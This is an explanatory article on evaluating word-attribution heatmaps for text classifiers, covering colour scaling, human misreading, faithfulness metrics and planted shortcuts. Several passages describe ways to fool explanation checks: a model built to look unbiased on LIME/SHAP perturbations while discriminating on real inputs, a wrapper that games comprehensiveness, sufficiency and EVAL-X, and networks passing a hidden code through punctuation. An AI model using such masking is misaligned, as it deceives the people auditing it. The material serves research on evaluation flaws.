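A poorly chosen colour scale can give a word the colour for the wrong sign. *Getting started*, the guide to the plotting package TextHeatmaps.jl, uses the example "I loved the concert but not the opening act", in which "loved" has a score of 2.5, "not" −1.4 and "concert" 0.3. One setting stretches the colours from the lowest score to the highest, which puts the neutral midpoint at 0.55 instead of 0. "Concert" then comes out blue, the colour for negative words, and so does "the", which has a score of zero. The guide advises against using this setting with the default colours.

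Some researchers also hide some of the scores. *Negative Flux Aggregation to Estimate Feature Attributions* (2023), a paper on image classifiers, gives every score below the 80th percentile the lowest colour and every score above the 99th percentile the highest. In a text of 20 words, this would leave about four words coloured, even if the method had spread its scores almost evenly. *LibraGrad* (2024), also on images, removes negative scores before drawing the heatmap, which therefore shows no evidence against the label.

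Scaling each text's scores separately hides how strong the attributions are. The shapiq library, which computes Shapley values and interactions, does this by default, dividing each score by the largest absolute score in the same sentence. Suppose a classifier labels two reviews negative, "the ending was atrocious" and "the ending was abrupt", and each word's score in the second is a tenth of the matching score in the first. After scaling, the two heatmaps have the same colours.

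| Word | Score, first review | Score, second review | Colour strength in both, scaled separately | Colour strength in second, shared scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.02 | 0.002 | 4% | 0.4% |
| ending | 0.10 | 0.010 | 20% | 2% |
| was | 0.03 | 0.003 | 6% | 0.6% |
| atrocious / abrupt | 0.50 | 0.050 | 100% | 10% |

If these are Shapley values, the words of the first review together raise the probability of "negative" by 0.65, and the words of the second raise it by only 0.065. But the two heatmaps have identical colours, so a reader would conclude that "abrupt" counted as heavily as "atrocious".

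shapiq lets the user set one maximum for several sentences, which produces the last column. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024) recommends the same for images. It takes the 99th percentile of the whole set as the maximum, because a single extreme score would otherwise leave everything else nearly white. A shared scale makes sense only within one method, since different methods compute different quantities.

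### What a few good examples leave out

Even a well-drawn heatmap is weak evidence if the author hand-picked it. Suppose a method highlights sensible words in only 30% of texts. An author who looks through 20 texts has a 96% chance of finding at least three good ones, which is enough for a figure. Three texts drawn at random would all look good only about 3% of the time. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, point out that this selection can be unintentional, and compare inspecting pictures to a Rorschach test, in which researchers see what they already believe.

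Readers do something similar when they know the label, because they can supply their own reasons for it. *Testing the effectiveness of saliency-based explainability in NLP using randomized survey-based experiments* (Rahimi and Jain, 2022) showed 56 people ten reviews, each with the label RoBERTa had given it. Five reviews had the top five words according to the gradient highlighted, and the other five had random words highlighted, excluding the real top five. Participants judged whether the highlighted words strongly suggested the label. On average, they accepted 4.02 of the five real explanations but rejected only 2.41 of the five random ones.

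Readers accepted 80% of the real explanations and 52% of the random ones, so they did notice a difference. Rahimi and Jain suspect that readers accepted random highlights because they invented links between the words and the label. Some may instead have agreed with the label, which they could check by reading the review. The random words may also have included sentiment words that the gradient had ranked sixth or lower. People who see a figure with only real explanations have nothing to compare them with.

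Random words are also an easy standard to beat. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a study in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people, and standard statistics indicated brain activity related to emotion. The paper argues that explanation methods have the same problem, because many produce plausible results for networks with random weights. In the hardest cases, a result is far better than chance but no better than one from a randomised network. Heatmaps of only the trained classifier cannot rule this out. The earlier LSTM on film reviews was such a case, with nearly the same human agreement before and after training.

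Leavitt and Morcos describe a useful control from research on images. An edge detector, which traces outlines without using the classifier, produced pictures very similar to those of several attribution methods. People find outlines meaningful, so the pictures looked right whether or not they reflected the model. For text, a list of common sentiment words could serve as a similar control. If colouring every word on the list gives much the same picture as the attribution method, the method's heatmap may show only what the words ordinarily mean.

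A heatmap also has one colour per word, so it cannot show how combinations of words affect the classifier's output. Suppose two classifiers give the following probabilities of "positive".

| Text | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| not | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| bad | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| not bad | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Classifier A has learned that "not" reverses "bad". Classifier B scores each word as mildly positive, even "bad" on its own, and adds the scores. For the text "not bad", the Shapley values are 0.25 for "not" and 0.05 for "bad" in both classifiers, so the heatmaps are identical even though only classifier A handles negation.

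*Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components* (2025) measured such joint effects in DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, by completing sentences such as "this movie is". "Not bad" had a strong joint effect that neither word had alone. In "horribly bad" the two words largely duplicated each other, and in "really bad" nearly all the effect came from "bad". Software can calculate these interactions, but standard heatmaps leave them out. For example, shapiq's sentence plot shows only single-word scores.

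### How readers misjudge the colours

A reader may also misread a heatmap that is accurate and chosen fairly. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 50 crowd workers, who each saw 150 short review sentences with the words in different strengths of red. The workers believed that the colours showed what had mattered to a sentiment classifier, but the researchers had assigned the colours at random. The workers rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, from 1 to 7, giving 7,500 ratings in total.

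If people read only the colour, nothing else about a word should affect its rating. To check this, Schuff and colleagues fitted a statistical model that allows for nonlinear effects and for some workers generally giving higher ratings than others. They repeated the study with 25 German speakers and a supposed fact-checking model, and again in English with 60 new workers and real scores from integrated gradients. The table shows which factors other than colour had a significant effect.

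| Factor | English, random scores | German, random scores | English, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the word | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Length of the sentence | Yes | Yes | No |
| How far the worker was through the session | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rank of the word's colour within the sentence | Yes | No | Yes |
| How positive or negative the word is | Yes | Not tested | No |
| How common the word is | No | No | Yes |
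| Position, capital letters, grammatical role | No | Yes | No |

Only word length had an effect in all three studies. In English, ratings rose with length up to about eight letters and then fell. Schuff and colleagues attribute the rise to the larger coloured area behind a longer word. Some of the other differences between the studies may have arisen because the third had only 3,000 ratings for ordinary heatmaps.

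The workers' comments show how their own opinions affected the ratings. One worker noticed that a full stop was red but rated it only 3, because they didn't see why a full stop would matter. If a heatmap had correctly shown that a classifier relied on punctuation, this worker would not have learned it. Workers also rated words with a strong sentiment higher than their colour justified, which makes a classifier look more sensible than it is.

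These effects are real, but in the first study colour influenced the ratings far more than anything else, and words with stronger colours nearly always got higher ratings. Someone comparing a dark word with a pale one will usually judge correctly. The distortions matter more for words with similar colours, or for short words and punctuation.

Schuff and colleagues tested two remedies in the third study. The first replaced the colours with a bar of fixed width above each word. This removed the effect of word length, as one would expect, since long words no longer got a larger coloured area. The second used the statistical model from the first study to predict which words people would overrate or underrate, and made their colours paler or stronger to compensate. This removed the drift in ratings over the session but distorted the effect of word length in a new way. Neither remedy fixed most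 of the other effects. The bars also failed to stop people from judging words relative to the rest of the sentence, which the researchers had hoped they would do.

The colouring of neighbouring words also affects how important a word seems. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, repeated the experiment with 150 sentences from Wikipedia and confirmed the effect of word length. With random scores, a strongly coloured neighbour made an unrelated word seem less important. If the two words formed a phrase, as in "New York", a strongly coloured "New" could make "York" seem more important. With real SHAP scores, the effects within phrases came from the word on the right instead. The evidence that neighbours influence readers is therefore stronger than the evidence for any rule about the direction of that influence, and a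 designer could not easily correct for it.

### Highlighting whole sentences

If readers see phrases rather than separate words, highlighting larger units might suit them better. *More Than Words* (Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) compares highlighted words with sentences. A sentence's score can be the sum of its words' scores, or SHAP can remove whole sentences and measure the effect directly.

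With the direct method, sentence explanations of film reviews were more stable than token explanations. When the researchers retrained BERT with a different seed, the top quarter of sentences stayed exactly the same in 53% of reviews, while the top quarter of tokens changed in every review. On Wikipedia articles, which average 117 sentences compared with 10 in the reviews, token explanations were more stable. The advantage of sentence explanations may therefore depend on having few sentences to choose from.

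The researchers then asked crowd workers to label film reviews as positive or negative and Wikipedia articles as promotional or neutral. One group saw plain text, another saw highlighted words and a third saw highlighted sentences. The highlights always covered 10% of the text. The times are for a full set of 50 texts.

| Highlighting | Film reviews, correct | Film reviews, time | Wikipedia, correct | Wikipedia, time |
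|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 2,111 s | 62% | 2,292 s |
| Words | 80% | 2,084 s | 61% | 3,134 s |
| Sentences | 84% | 2,104 s | 65% | 2,047 s |

Sentences did better than words on both datasets, but the difference in accuracy did not meet Zafar and colleagues' own threshold for significance, although they call the improvement significant. They required a p-value below 0.017 because they made several comparisons, and the p-values were 0.03 on film reviews and 0.10 on Wikipedia. They also treated all the answers as independent, although each worker gave 50. Each group had only 12 to 15 workers, so a few slow or careless people could have produced much of the difference in time.

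More surprisingly, people judged film reviews best when nothing was highlighted. They could already judge most reviews by reading them, and the colours may have distracted them from the rest of the text. Highlighted sentences may help with harder material such as the Wikipedia articles, but the gain of three percentage points over plain text is too small to be sure.

Scores for sentences also describe the classifier less precisely than scores for words. When BERT classified film reviews, removing tokens in order of their SHAP scores changed the prediction after 15% of the text was gone, whereas removing whole sentences in order changed it after 61%. A highlighted sentence gives the reader context, but most of its words may have had little to do with the decision. A developer who wants to know whether a classifier relies on the phrase "3 out of 10" needs the scores for words.

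### What heatmaps are good for

Heatmaps are still useful because they can show a developer something nobody thought to mark, which a human agreement score cannot do. For example, a person might notice at a glance the message headers in the atheism post, the weight on the first token in ModernBERT, or the quotation marks in the newspaper excerpts. Leavitt and Morcos are critical of heatmaps, but they also say that intuition is essential and ask researchers to use it as the starting point for hypotheses they can test.

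People cannot tell whether a surprising heatmap comes from a flawed model or a flawed explanation, as Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) note in *Unifying VXAI*, a review of ways to evaluate explanations. If a heatmap highlights a full stop, the classifier may rely on punctuation or the explanation method may favour it. A sensible heatmap is ambiguous too, because an unfaithful method can produce a plausible explanation for a flawed classifier. A surprising heatmap is still more useful for debugging, because it gives the developer something specific to check.

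Developers can also miss a fault because they look at the wrong texts. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (Idahl, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) describes a BERT classifier that had wrongly learned to treat the word "movie" as praise. The fault is easy to notice in a heatmap, but only if the sentence contains "movie", and fewer than 3.3% of the sentences do. A developer who inspects ten random sentences has at most a 29% chance of seeing one that does, and needs to inspect about 90 for a 95% chance.

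Looking at more heatmaps is a slow solution. Idahl and colleagues suggest summarising explanations first, for example by grouping similar ones. A simpler method is to list the words with the highest average attribution across the dataset, then read texts that contain the unexpected ones. "Movie" would probably appear near the top of this list.

### Turning an observation into a test

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that a claim must be falsifiable to be useful for debugging. It requires the claim to predict the effects of intervening on the model and to have clear criteria for success or failure. "The highlights look sensible" meets neither condition, but a claim such as "the classifier treats a closing full stop as evidence that a review is positive" can meet both.

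Suppose a developer has noticed dark full stops in a few heatmaps of positive reviews. The first step is to find out how common they are in other positive reviews. The developer draws 100 of these at random, uses the same colour scale for all the heatmaps, and decides in advance what counts as dark, such as being among the three highest scores. If 62 of the heatmaps have a dark full stop, the share among all positive reviews is probably between 52% and 72%. The developer should publish all 100 heatmaps, or at least a random selection, and draw a separate sample to study misclassified reviews.

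Judges testing a claim that the highlights look sensible should not know where each heatmap came from. For each text, they see the real heatmap beside a control, in random order, and choose the one that better explains the label. The result shows only how the real heatmaps compare with that control. Over 100 texts, a judge who guesses will choose the real heatmap about 50 times and has a 3% chance of choosing it at least 60 times.

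| Control heatmap | What it means if judges do not prefer the real one |
|---|---|
| The same scores, shuffled among the words | The position of the colours looks no better than chance |
| Scores from an untrained copy of the classifier | The sensible look does not depend on what the classifier learned |
| A list of sentiment words, coloured without using the classifier | The picture looks no more sensible than the words' ordinary meanings would make it |

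A clear preference for the real heatmap shows that people find it more convincing than the control. To learn whether the classifier uses the full stop, the developer has to edit the text. The developer first writes down a prediction, for instance that deleting a dark full stop will lower the probability of "positive" by at least 0.05 in most reviews, and that deleting a pale comma will not. Many reviews lack a closing full stop, so deleting one is less likely to disrupt the classifier than deleting a word from the middle of a sentence. The developer can also add a full stop to reviews that lack one as a second test.

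The developer should also delete full stops that were pale in the heatmap. If the probability falls by 0.05 in 70 of 100 reviews with a dark full stop and in 10 of 100 with a pale one, the colour shows where the classifier relies on full stops. If the counts are 70 and 68, the classifier does use full stops, but their colour shows almost nothing about which reviews they matter in.

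## Does a high score from people mean the explanation is true to the model?

A high score from people shows that an explanation matches what they would have said or expected. Such an explanation is also true to the model only if the model relies on the same words as people do, which the score doesn't measure. For example, if a developer suspects that a classifier relies on full stops, readers can only say whether a full stop seems a sensible reason for calling a review positive. To find out whether the classifier uses them, the developer has to delete some and see whether its predictions change.

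### The argument against human judges

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg separate plausibility from faithfulness and argue that nobody should measure faithfulness by asking people how good an explanation is. People need an explanation because they don't understand how the model reached its predictions, so they cannot tell a correct explanation from a wrong one. Comparing explanations with words that annotators marked has the same defect, because annotators can record only their own reasons for a label.

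Jacovi and Goldberg also want tests of faithfulness to avoid gold labels, which reflect what the model should have done, and people's success at a task. To show why task success should be excluded, they imagine a heatmap that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Suppose the classifier chooses between two labels and is right on 80 of 100 texts. A user who accepts its label when content words are highlighted, and otherwise picks the other label, will be right on all 100. The heatmap makes the user more accurate without showing what the classifier used.

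False explanations matter most when someone acts on them. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and a convincing but false explanation for it. They think this may be the worst case, because a judge who found the explanation odd would at least have a reason to doubt it.

The argument is sound for people who know nothing about the model except its output. But someone who knows one other fact about the model can check an explanation against that fact, even without understanding the rest. Jacovi and Goldberg do not rule out every experiment with people either, since they list having people guess the model's output among the existing tests of faithfulness.

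They also object to calling a method simply faithful or unfaithful. Every explanation is simpler than the network it describes, so a critic can always find a text on which it fails. They would rather know how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or group of texts.

### A classifier that relies on a hospital's name

*Learn from A Rationalist* (Dai and Goebel, 2026) describes a model that predicts cancer from the name of the hospital in a radiology report, because its training data were biased. Suppose the report reads "Northgate Hospital: irregular mass in left lung", and a classifier gives the following outputs for the full report and for parts of it.

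| Text given to the classifier | Probability of "cancer" |
|---|---|
| The full report | 0.95 |
| Without "Northgate Hospital" | 0.20 |
| Without "irregular mass" | 0.93 |
| Only "Northgate Hospital" | 0.90 |
| Only "irregular mass" | 0.25 |

The hospital's name determines the prediction, and the symptoms hardly matter, so a correct explanation ranks "Northgate" and "Hospital" first. Doctors asked to mark the reasons for the label would mark "irregular" and "mass", which gives the top two words of the correct explanation a token-F1 of 0. Even if it ranks the two marked words third and fourth, its average precision is 0.42, below the 0.48 expected from a random order. An explanation that ranks "irregular" and "mass" first is wrong about the classifier but scores a perfect 1 on both measures.

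Dai and Goebel conclude that the hospital's name is not a bad rationale, because it accurately shows what the model learned and people can see from it that the prediction may be unreliable. They accept that agreement with people can be somewhat useful, since human knowledge often overlaps with the patterns in the data, but write that it "should not be viewed as an objective metric".

Dai and Goebel's own measure is accuracy under a limit on the number of words. It suits systems like theirs, in which one network selects words and a second classifies the text from those words alone. With BERT as both networks, the system labelled 91.2% of film reviews correctly from about a tenth of the words, compared with 91.4% for BERT with the whole text. This result doesn't depend on annotators' opinions, but it doesn't guarantee that the selected words are reasons for the label. As Dai and Goebel acknowledge,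 the two networks can develop a private code. The first might keep a comma in every negative review and a full stop in every positive one, and the second would then predict perfectly from punctuation. The measure also can't compare LIME with saliency on an existing classifier.

A developer can also deliberately produce an explanation that is wrong but looks sensible. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack on LIME and Kernel SHAP, which both query the classifier with altered copies of the text. The attacker trains a model that discriminates on real inputs but gives unbiased outputs on the altered copies, so the explanations show no bias. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025), a study of hate-speech detection, lists such masking among the reasons to doubt that explanations reliably reveal bias. A panel of readers would probably give these explanations high marks, because the attack keeps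 out the words they would object to.

### Removing the words, or keeping only them

The probabilities in the table above are enough to score both explanations without asking anyone. Let f(x) be the probability of the predicted label for the text x, and let e be the words that the explanation selects. DeYoung and colleagues defined two measures in ERASER:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without e)

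sufficiency = f(x) − f(e alone)

Comprehensiveness is high if the prediction depends on the selected words. Sufficiency is close to zero if those words alone support the prediction as strongly as the full text does, so lower values are better.

| Selected words | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Northgate, Hospital | 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75 | 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05 |
| irregular, mass | 0.95 − 0.93 = 0.02 | 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70 |

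The correct explanation scores better on both measures, although the doctors gave the wrong one better marks. Published sufficiency scores don't all use the same sign. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) reverses it so that higher is better, which turns 0.05 and 0.70 into −0.05 and −0.70.

### When agreement with people is worth measuring

Some uses of highlights do not require faithfulness. Bastings and colleagues mention text annotation, where plausible highlights can speed up the work. A program that highlights the insult in a long post helps a moderator find it, even if the classifier flagged the post for another reason. For this purpose, overlap with the words people marked roughly measures what the moderator needs. But the moderator would be wrong to take the highlights as proof that the classifier works properly.

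Agreement with people can also be evidence of faithfulness if other tests have shown that the classifier relies on the words people would choose. Suppose people mark one word in each of 100 ten-word reviews, and edits show that the classifier relies on that word in 90 of them. A perfectly faithful method would match people in 90 reviews, and a random choice would match them in about 10, so a method that scores 15 is almost certainly poor. But a method that scores 95 is not better than one that scores 90, because in at least five reviews it must have picked people's word when the classifier relied on something else. A developer looking for faults most needs to see those reviews.

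Lu and Ma argue that a method can do well on both agreement with people and faithfulness to the model. They used GPT-4's choice of important words in place of human marks and tested faithfulness by replacing words with padding. The table gives their results for BERT on 89 newsgroup posts. Lower sufficiency is better.

| Source of the selected words | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
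| Shapley values | 0.89 | −0.06 |
| LIME | 0.69 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Attention | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Input times gradient | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.22 | 0.61 |

Shapley values and LIME scored best on this test, and they also shared the most top words with GPT-4. But both methods work by removing words, so a test that removes words suits them. GPT-4 had no such advantage because it was given only the post and its topic, yet its words affected BERT's predictions more than those chosen by attention or the gradient methods. BERT apparently relied on many of the words a reader would pick, and agreement is informative only when a model does this.

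The result does not show that agreement with people and faithfulness to the model usually occur together. GPT-4 ranked every word in the film-review sentences and spoken-style commands, and its rankings correlated only weakly with those of the explanation methods. In the 2020 benchmark by Atanasova and colleagues, Shapley values agreed fairly well with people about film reviews but did badly on faithfulness.

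Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, report a trade-off between agreement with people and comprehensiveness. They explained classifiers that compare two texts, such as a claim and the evidence for it. Some explanations scored single tokens, and others scored pairs of phrases, one from each text. The phrase pairs agreed better with people's marks, but the single tokens had higher comprehensiveness. People may find it natural to match a phrase in the claim with one in the evidence, but the phrases also include words that matter little to the classifier. The two studies are compatible, because a method can score well on both properties even though the best method for one need not be the best for the other.

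### How to raise the scores without better explanations

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency depend on how the classifier responds to texts with words removed, which rarely resemble anything in its training data. If the probability falls when "Northgate Hospital" is removed, the name may have mattered, or the classifier may have reacted to the report being incomplete.

Hsia and colleagues exploited this weakness. They trained a BERT model to detect whether a text was an ordinary input, only the words selected by an explanation, or a text with those words removed. They also trained it to recognise which label the explanation was for. They then wrapped this detector around an existing classifier. The wrapper passed ordinary texts to the classifier, but it returned a probability of 1 for the predicted label when given only the selected words, and 0 when given a text without them.

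Each explanation consisted of the top 10% of tokens. The table gives the scores for film reviews, with the sign of sufficiency set so that higher is better.

| Explanation | Comprehensiveness, before / after | Sufficiency, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 / 0.89 | −0.11 / −0.09 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 / 0.83 | −0.08 / −0.09 |
| LIME | 0.38 / 0.82 | −0.01 / 0.00 |
| Random words | 0.01 / 0.65 | −0.06 / 0.12 |

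The manipulation left the classifier's F1 at 92.4 and didn't change its predictions or explanations for ordinary test reviews. Afterwards, random words scored higher on comprehensiveness than any real method had before.

On film reviews, sufficiency hardly changed for the three real methods because the classifier was already about 86% confident when it saw only the selected words, which left little room for improvement. The gains were larger on a set of yes-or-no questions about paragraphs, where the scores for integrated gradients rose from 0.00 to 0.25 on sufficiency and from 0.03 to 0.73 on comprehensiveness. The published scores for random words are identical on both datasets, which looks like a copying error, so the figures for the real methods are safer evidence.

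In the hospital example, such a wrapper could give the wrong explanation the best possible scores. It would return 0 for the report without "irregular mass" and 1 for those two words alone. Comprehensiveness would be 0.95 and sufficiency, as defined in ERASER, would be −0.05, even though the classifier would still label real reports by the hospital's name.

The experiment shows that two models can behave identically on every real text and still get very different scores. Comparing explanations of one fixed classifier is therefore safer than comparing scores across classifiers, particularly if someone trained one of the classifiers to score well. Ordinary scores may be less misleading than those in the experiment, because most developers do not build wrappers.

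One proposed remedy is to delete the top-ranked words from all the texts, train a new classifier on what is left, and check whether accuracy falls further than after random deletions. Sarpong and Commey consider this one of the more defensible tests, though it takes a lot of computation. Hsia and colleagues object that the new classifier is not the one that needed explaining. In the hospital example, a classifier trained on reports without hospital names might learn the symptoms and be just as accurate. The correct explanation would then fail the test.

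Hsia and colleagues also gamed EVAL-X, a measure meant to avoid the problem of unfamiliar texts. EVAL-X uses a separate model, trained on texts with random words hidden, to predict the label from the selected words. They got perfect scores by using the choice of words as a code for the label, much like the commas and full stops described above.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness with respect to a stated set of edits and a stated tolerance. An attribution is faithful if its scores predict the effect of each edit to within the tolerance and the model's training covered texts edited in this way. Suppose the tolerance is 0.05 and an explanation implies that deleting the hospital's name will lower the probability by 0.75. If the probability actually falls by 0.72, the explanation passes for that edit. This definition makes the claim precise and removes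 the doubt about unfamiliar texts, but an ordinary classifier that was not trained on texts with missing words must be retrained to qualify.

### What sufficiency tracks

Sufficiency is also hard to interpret when nobody has manipulated the model. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* examines what the score means when the rationale is a set of words marked by people. The study used four models of similar size and six datasets, including film reviews, hate speech and sentence pairs. For each text, it took the probability the model gave the correct label when it saw the full text and subtracted the probability it gave that label when it saw only the rationale.

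The study found no reliable sign that models classified texts with scores near or below zero more accurately, learned more easily which words belonged to the rationales, or gained more from training on them. All three would be expected if such a score meant that the rationale was informative. Most of the models were most accurate on the texts with the highest scores, the opposite of what the researchers expected. The researchers suggest calling the score "contextual impact", because it reflects how the rest of the text affects the prediction.

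A small example supports the new name. Suppose "the greatest" alone gets a probability of 0.90 for "positive". The full text gets 0.95 in a review where the other words add a little more praise, and 0.60 in one where the reviewer complains about the ending. The sufficiency scores are 0.05 and −0.30. The rationale and the model's response to it are the same in both reviews, so the difference in scores comes entirely from the context.

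The link between high scores and correct predictions follows partly from the formula. If the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.95, the score can be anything from −0.05 to 0.95. If it gives the correct label only 0.10, the score cannot exceed 0.10. Misclassified texts can therefore almost never get the highest scores, whatever their rationales contain. This doesn't affect the main conclusion that a sufficiency score on its own is weak evidence of how informative a rationale is.

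*Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability* (Metzner, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion in medicine. The study used 99,125 highlights from cancer pathology reports as extra training examples for two models that identify where a cancer began. Specialists had made the highlights while checking an automated system, when they disagreed with its leading suggestion. The highlights are therefore plausible almost by definition, but they record a specialist's reasons for choosing a diagnosis, not a model's.

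Metzner and colleagues tried to keep only the better highlights by using sufficiency, which they rescaled so that 1 is best. The scores below are macro F1, which gives rare and common cancers equal weight.

| Extra training examples | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.567 | 0.597 |
| All highlights | 0.571 | 0.617 |
| Highlights with sufficiency above 0.2 | 0.586 | 0.620 |
| Highlights with sufficiency above 0.817 | 0.580 | 0.610 |
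| The same number of full reports | 0.611 | 0.625 |

A strict filter did worse than a lenient one for both models, and worse than no filter for the second model. This tests whether sufficiency is useful for choosing training data, not whether it measures faithfulness, but it is still a poor result for a score that should pick out the most informative words.

Other measures of faithfulness don't answer this question reliably either. Sarpong and Commey cite evidence that several popular ones correlate only weakly with each other, and that the explanation method that scores highest on one measure often scores lowest on another. Each measure relies on an inference about which words the model used, so when they disagree, nobody knows which is right.

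### Planting a word that the model must use

Researchers can avoid that inference by deciding in advance which words the model will use. Bastings and colleagues did this by planting shortcuts, which are artificial tokens that give away the label. They used three types:

- A single token sets the label. For example, any text with the token "#1" has label 1.
- A token sets the label only if a second special token is also present.
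- Two tokens set the label by their order, so "#0" before "#1" means label 0 and the reverse means label 1.

They took real texts, inserted the tokens at random positions, and set the label by the rule, regardless of the text's content. Adding these examples to the original data made each dataset 20% larger. For the types with two tokens, they also inserted single tokens into ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that one token alone did not predict the label.

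They then checked that the models had learned the rule. On new texts with a shortcut, the models trained on the mixed data were right more than 99% of the time, compared with 50%, or chance, for models trained only on the original data. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by no more than 0.6 percentage points.

An explanation method should then rank the planted tokens first. Precision is the share of top-ranked tokens that were planted, counting the top one or two depending on the type. The table gives the results for film-review sentences. These average about 20 tokens, so a random guess would find a single planted token about 5% of the time.

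| Method | BERT: one token / token in context / ordered pair | LSTM: one token / token in context / ordered pair |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency, norm | 0.99 / 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.95 / 0.50 / 0.51 |
| Saliency, mean | 0.41 / 0.44 / 0.42 | 0.28 / 0.23 / 0.28 |
| Input times gradient | 0.29 / 0.58 / 0.31 | 1.00 / 0.76 / 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 / 0.58 / 0.71 | 1.00 / 0.87 / 0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | 0.98 / 0.88 / 0.77 | 1.00 / 0.84 / 0.85 |

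Saliency with the norm found nearly every planted token in BERT. Human judges would have rejected almost all of those explanations, because "#1" isn't a reason to like a film. On the LSTM, the same method usually found only one token of a pair. Input times gradient worked well on the LSTM and poorly on BERT. No method was best on both models, so a developer cannot assume that a ranking of methods on one model holds for the other.

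Settings mattered as much as the choice of method. Changing from the norm to the mean more than halved saliency's precision on BERT. For integrated gradients on the ordered pairs, switching the baseline from mask tokens to padding tokens lowered precision from 0.71 to 0.14. On a set of toxic comments, LIME's precision for a single token in BERT rose from 0.67 with 100 altered copies of the text to 0.98 with 1,000.

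The planted tokens give researchers independent knowledge of what the model relied on, which human rationales cannot. But the tokens are very simple, since they are new to the model, never point to the wrong label, and decide the label by themselves. A method that finds one decisive token may do much worse on an ordinary review, where the classifier combines weak evidence from many words.

A method can get a perfect score without showing the whole rule. For an ordered pair, it only has to highlight "#0" and "#1", and the highlights look the same whether or not the classifier uses their order. Bastings and colleagues also note that they tested only English texts with two labels, and they trained each model once. Explanations change with the random seed, so small differences in their tables are unreliable, though this is less of a concern for a gap as large as the one between 0.99 and 0.41.

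### Shortcuts made of ordinary words

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) followed up this work with more natural shortcuts. They planted actors' names in film reviews and trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to classify the reviews. One actor appeared only in positive training reviews and another only in negative ones. The names occurred in about 0.3% of the training reviews, a far smaller share than Bastings and colleagues used.

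This was enough to change the predictions. The models classified 84% of positive test reviews correctly with the original actor's name, but only 54% after the researchers replaced it with the name from the negative reviews. Making the opposite swap in negative reviews lowered accuracy from 70% to 33%. The drop measures how much the models relied on the names, so researchers can also use shortcuts that decide only some cases. When the names occurred in 1% of the training reviews, the models followed them almost completely.

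Eshuijs and colleagues then examined the network's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. A few heads in the later layers responded to the planted names and pushed the output towards a label. Switching these heads off reduced the average drop in accuracy from 30 points to 6, which is strong evidence that they caused most of it. The researchers used this finding to develop a new attribution method, which traces the contributions of such heads back to individual tokens.

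To test it, they put either the planted name or a random one into 1,000 positive reviews and compared the names' scores. The new method and LIME both separated the planted name from random names better than integrated gradients did. The new method also left a wider gap between the two groups of scores, which makes it easier to choose a cut-off.

This test is easier than the one by Bastings and colleagues in one respect, because a name only has to score higher when it is a shortcut, not outrank every other word in the review. A developer who doesn't already suspect the actor might still overlook the name. Eshuijs and colleagues add that their method could mislead on a classifier that uses the whole review properly. Such a model may gather its evidence at the final full stop, and the method would then highlight the full stop instead of the words that supplied the evidence.

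A faithfulness score near zero could mean that the attributions are wrong or that the test cannot detect correct ones, as *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) points out. The paper applies SHAP to features inside a language model rather than to words. To tell these possibilities apart, it uses pairs of sentences that differ by one deleted word. The original sentence must contain exactly one word from a list of positive and negative words, because a second one would still carry the sentiment after the deletion. Removing a positive word should make the model's output less positive, and a working test should detect the change.

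This check relies on human knowledge of which words carry sentiment, so it assumes that the model responds to those words roughly as people do. Here, the researcher can test that assumption before scoring any explanation by running the model on both sentences and comparing the outputs.
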